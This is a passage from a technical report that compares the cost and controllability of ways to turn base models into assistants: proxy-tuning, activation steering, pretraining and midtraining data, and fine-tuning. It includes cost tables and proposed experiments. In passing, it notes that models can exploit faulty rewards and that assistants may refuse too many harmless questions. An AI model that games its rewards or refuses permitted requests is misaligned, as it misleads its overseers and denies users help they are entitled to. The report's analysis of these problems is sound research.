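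Following instructions is one of the quicker skills to train this way. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, cites Microsoft AI figures in which a typical attempt took 2 minutes for an instruction-following task and 93 minutes for a software engineering task. Lambert also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that pretraining's share of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined computing capacity fell from 67% to 7% between early 2024 and late 2026, while post-training's share rose from 5% to 55%.

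Much of that spending probably goes on reasoning and long tasks, so it would be unfair to count all of it against fine-tuning when comparing it with a prompt that only makes a base model answer questions. But a developer who wants those other skills has to pay for the training anyway, because the prompt does not provide them. Adding instruction-following tasks to training that is already under way costs relatively little.

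### The cost of guidance and steering

Proxy-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model with two 7-billion-parameter models means running 84 billion parameters for every token instead of 70 billion, or 20% more computation. With a 13-billion-parameter base model and the same two smaller models, the computation roughly doubles.

Liu and colleagues measured larger delays. Responses took about 1.5 times as long for the 70B model and 2.4 times as long for the 13B model, mainly because the three models ran one after another. Running them at the same time nearly removed the delay in an early test but used three processors instead of one.

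Proxy-tuning saves time in training. Liu and colleagues found that fully fine-tuning a 7B model took about a fifteenth as long as training a 70B model with LoRA on the same hardware. On GSM8K, the methods that used more training compute scored higher: 53.9% for the proxy-tuned 70B model, 63.0% with LoRA and 67.9% with full fine-tuning.

With enough use, the extra computation from running the two helpers outweighs this saving. Fully fine-tuning the 7B model instead of the 70B one saves 6 × 63 billion operations per training token, and running the helpers adds 2 × 14 billion per token of use. The two amounts are equal at 13.5 tokens of use for every training token. With a billion training tokens and 1,000 tokens per request, that is 13.5 million requests.

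Proxy-tuning changed the base model's first choice of token at only 17.3% of positions in open-ended answers, so a method that skipped the other positions could use less computation. Restricting proxy-tuning to the start of each answer worked poorly because the base model tended to repeat itself endlessly afterward. Nudging uses only one helper model. A 7B helper that processes everything a 70B base model writes adds about 10% to the base model's computation.

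Activation steering with a fixed vector adds almost nothing to the cost of a request.

### The "finetuner's fallacy"

A method that makes pretraining more expensive can still save money if it lets the developer use a smaller model. In March 2026, researchers coined the term "finetuner's fallacy" for the belief that fine-tuning a large existing model is the cheapest way to adapt it to a subject. They argue that this belief ignores the cost of running the larger model.

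Researchers tested adding subject data to pretraining with symbolic music, chemistry and mathematical proofs, using about 300 million tokens of data for each. They pretrained one model with 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of general text, and others on the same amount of text with up to 5% from the subject. At 5%, pretraining went through the subject data about 33 times. They then fine-tuned all the models on that data.

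Early exposure lowered the final loss on new text from the subject by 0.8% for chemistry, 1.5% for proofs and 2.0% for music. Ordinary pretraining needed 1.4 to 1.75 times as many pretraining tokens to reach the same loss. For proofs, the 1-billion-parameter model with early exposure did better than a conventionally pretrained 3-billion-parameter model. It closed 81% of the gap to the larger model for music and 23% for chemistry.

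Repeating a small dataset so often risks overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse on new ones. The researchers predict when this will happen by adding two power laws. If D is the number of pretraining tokens,

- training loss = A × Dᵇ + C, where b is negative
- gap between test and training loss = G × Dᵍ, where g is positive
- test loss = training loss + gap

Suppose further pretraining lowers the training loss by 0.10. If the gap between training and test loss grows by 0.04, the test loss still falls by 0.06. If the gap grows by 0.15, the test loss rises by 0.05. The exponents depend on the share of subject data, and a larger share makes the gap grow faster.

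Using only runs with at most 5% subject data, the researchers correctly predicted that a model with 10% would start overfitting at around 70 billion tokens. They also predicted that a 2% share would overtake a 5% share at about 280 billion tokens. A developer can therefore choose the mixture from a few small runs, and should use a smaller share for longer pretraining.

The researchers estimate that pretraining the 1-billion-parameter model becomes cheaper than fine-tuning the 3-billion-parameter one after about a trillion tokens of use. The operation counts above put that point earlier, at about 300 billion tokens, so it depends on the assumptions. At a billion tokens a day, a service would take nearly three years to reach a trillion tokens and about ten months to reach 300 billion. Few models stay in use for three years, so the method mainly suits busy services.

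These experiments concern subject knowledge, so applying their results to instruction following is an inference, though Akter and colleagues' results with early reasoning data support it. Early exposure helped least with chemistry, which the researchers attribute to its similarity to ordinary web text. The web also contains many questions with answers, so early instruction data may likewise bring only a small gain. Every model in the comparison still went through fine-tuning.

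### The cost of changing one's mind

Developers often want to change an assistant's behaviour after testing it, for example because it refuses too many harmless questions. For the largest K2-Horizon model, repeating the fine-tuning would take about 2% as much computation as repeating the pretraining. A developer who repeats the pretraining also has to repeat the post-training.

Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, describes how the non-profit Open Athena pretrained one model, Snowball, on 10 trillion tokens and then made more than 100 post-trained versions of it. The released version descends from a sequence of 14 models. Revising a model this way is cheap but gives imprecise control, since most versions got worse on at least some benchmarks.

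Data added late in pretraining takes less computation to revise. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their documents about well-behaved AI by adding them at this stage. But changing the midtraining data still means repeating all later training, including post-training, which now takes much more computation than it used to.

Later training can also correct behaviour from pretraining, but not always easily. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on different base models differed in how strongly they favoured agency (such as ambition) over communion (such as care for others). More preference data reduced the difference between models built on Llama and Gemma, but a model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 preferences. Since reward models shape what an assistant learns, a developer can unintentionally pass on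 a bias from pretraining.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes first trying changes that need fewer resources, and continuing pretraining only if they all fail to shift a value. It calls such a value "pre-train locked". For the continued pretraining, the developer would select documents that express the desired value and include fewer that express the unwanted one.

The persistence of early training can make unwanted values hard to remove, but it can also preserve desired ones. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), ordinary base models became less safe as researchers reduced the share of safety data in fine-tuning, while models with earlier safety training remained stable. Developers cannot count on this persistence, however, since Baines and colleagues reversed a midtrained motive with only 164 examples.

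Brazilek and Tidmarsh also warn that the same methods can instil undesirable values. They call for audits of pretraining data and for developers to disclose such changes. Outsiders can read a published prompt, but finding a small set of influential documents among trillions of tokens is much harder.

### Eight criteria for control

Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, compare ways of adapting a model by eight criteria. Their ratings for four of the methods are:

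| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning and RLHF | LoRA | Simple steering vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability (stable behaviour when similar inputs vary) | Mixed | Good | Good | Good |
| Generalisation (works in new settings) | Mixed | Good | Good | Mixed |
| Specificity (leaves other behaviour alone) | Mixed | Poor | Mixed | Good |
| Compute efficiency | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Data efficiency | Good | Poor | Mixed | Good |
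| Composability (combines with other changes) | Good | Poor | Good | Mixed |
| Usability | Good | Poor | Poor | Mixed |
| Reversibility | Good | Poor | Good | Good |

Full fine-tuning is the standard method even though it rates well on only two criteria, reliability and generalisation. This is probably because those two matter most for a general assistant. A company can buy more computers and hire people who know how to train models, but it cannot easily sell an assistant whose behaviour changes with the wording of a request.

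Ostermann and colleagues similarly recommend changing the weights for broad, lasting changes, prompting for quick experiments and particular tasks, and steering for local or temporary changes. Turning a base model into an assistant is a broad, lasting change, so by their criteria it calls for changing the weights.

The ratings summarise earlier research, and Ostermann and colleagues call them "indicative rather than definitive". They don't cover how well each method works. Steering rates better than prompting on reliability and specificity, although prompting did much better than most steering methods in AxBench. The good rating for specificity includes a method that noticeably lowered MMLU scores, by 2% to 4%.

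A developer who has kept the base model can undo fine-tuning by loading the old weights, so the poor rating for reversibility reflects the difficulty of removing one behaviour while keeping the rest. LoRA avoids part of this problem because developers can detach the weights it adds. Some objections to fine-tuning therefore apply only to changing all the weights.

The criteria do not cover guidance models or changes to pretraining. The next table compares the main methods in this report by cost and control:

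| Method | Cost before release | Extra cost per request | How to change the behaviour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting a base model | Writing and testing a prompt | About 1,000 tokens to read, less with caching | Edit the prompt | Falls behind on newer models and in longer conversations |
| Proxy-tuning | Fine-tuning a small model | 20% more computation for a 70B model with two 7B helpers | Adjust the strength or replace the small model | Transfers little specialised skill |
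| Activation steering | Often dozens to hundreds of pairs of prompts | Almost none | Change or remove the vector | Usually controls one property at a time |
| Instruction fine-tuning | Example answers and about 6 operations per parameter per token | None | Fine-tune again | Can damage other abilities |
| Reinforcement learning | At least twice as much computation per token as fine-tuning | None | Change the rewards and train again | Models can exploit faulty rewards |
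| Instructions in pretraining | Converting or generating large amounts of text | None | Train further or repeat pretraining | No direct test against ordinary pretraining with fine-tuning |
| Values in midtraining | Generating documents and a short extra stage | None | Repeat midtraining and all later stages | Later training can override the values |

### Borrowing from fine-tuned models

Many of the alternatives avoid fine-tuning the final model but still use another fine-tuned model. Proxy-tuning and Nudging need one to guide every answer. Lin and colleagues wrote URIAL's example answers by hand but imitated the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

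Patel and colleagues used fine-tuned models to write the FineInstructions data, and Tice and colleagues used one to write their test questions. For every method, most studies also use a fine-tuned model as a judge.

Some of these kinds of dependence are more serious than others. Replacing a judge with human raters would make an experiment slower and more expensive, but the method would work the same way. People could also write a three-example prompt in place of a model, but not a billion training pairs. A guide is the hardest to replace, because proxy-tuning has no change to apply without it.

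A few methods need no fine-tuned model, such as Hewitt and colleagues' three rules and Korbak and colleagues' conditional training, but neither has yet produced a good assistant.

Borrowing from a public assistant can still be worthwhile for a single developer. Many companies can use the same assistant as a guide or to write data, so they do not all need to pay for post-training. But if every developer did this, nobody would produce better assistants to borrow from.

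### Why fine-tuning has survived

The simplest explanation is that fine-tuning gives better results. Zhao and colleagues' tests of prompting and Gan and colleagues' tests of guidance support this, but they compared a short prompt or a small helper with post-training on which a company had spent far more. The tests show which product is better, but they are weaker evidence about which method would work better if developers put equal work into each.

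Developers also keep post-training, rather than moving everything into pretraining, because they can revise it quickly. Prompts are even easier to change, though, so quick revision does not explain why developers do not rely on prompts instead.

A lack of tools may also keep developers from switching to steering. Ostermann and colleagues say that steering relies on custom code and manual tuning and lacks the shared libraries available for LoRA. However, Feuer describes open-source tools for reinforcement learning as immature and public data as scarce, and Open Athena built its own system anyway. Large companies could presumably do the same for steering if they expected it to work better, so the lack of tools is more likely to hold back small teams.

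The fourth explanation is that developers adopted the rival ideas but kept fine-tuning. For example, they now put instructions into midtraining and distil the effects of prompts into the weights. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning it. Two models with identical fine-tuning can then adopt different values, depending on the documents. Because midtraining changes what the model learns from fine-tuning, the two methods work better together than as alternatives.

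The available evidence best supports a combination of better results, quick revision and this absorption of other ideas. Separating them would take experiments that developers have not published:

- To test whether fine-tuning really gives better results, researchers could start from one recent base model and spend the same amount of money and staff time on each method. If a prompt or guidance model did as well and companies still did not use it, the explanation would have to be something else.
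- To measure the value of quick revision, they could request the same change from every method, such as fewer refusals of harmless medical questions. They would record the computation, the time taken and the effects on other behaviour.
- To test the importance of tools, they could give small teams an equally polished library for steering and for LoRA, then see which one the teams kept using.
- To measure absorption, developers could add more instruction data to midtraining and report how much instruction following each later stage still adds. If fine-tuning added less and less, it would be surviving mainly as a final correction.
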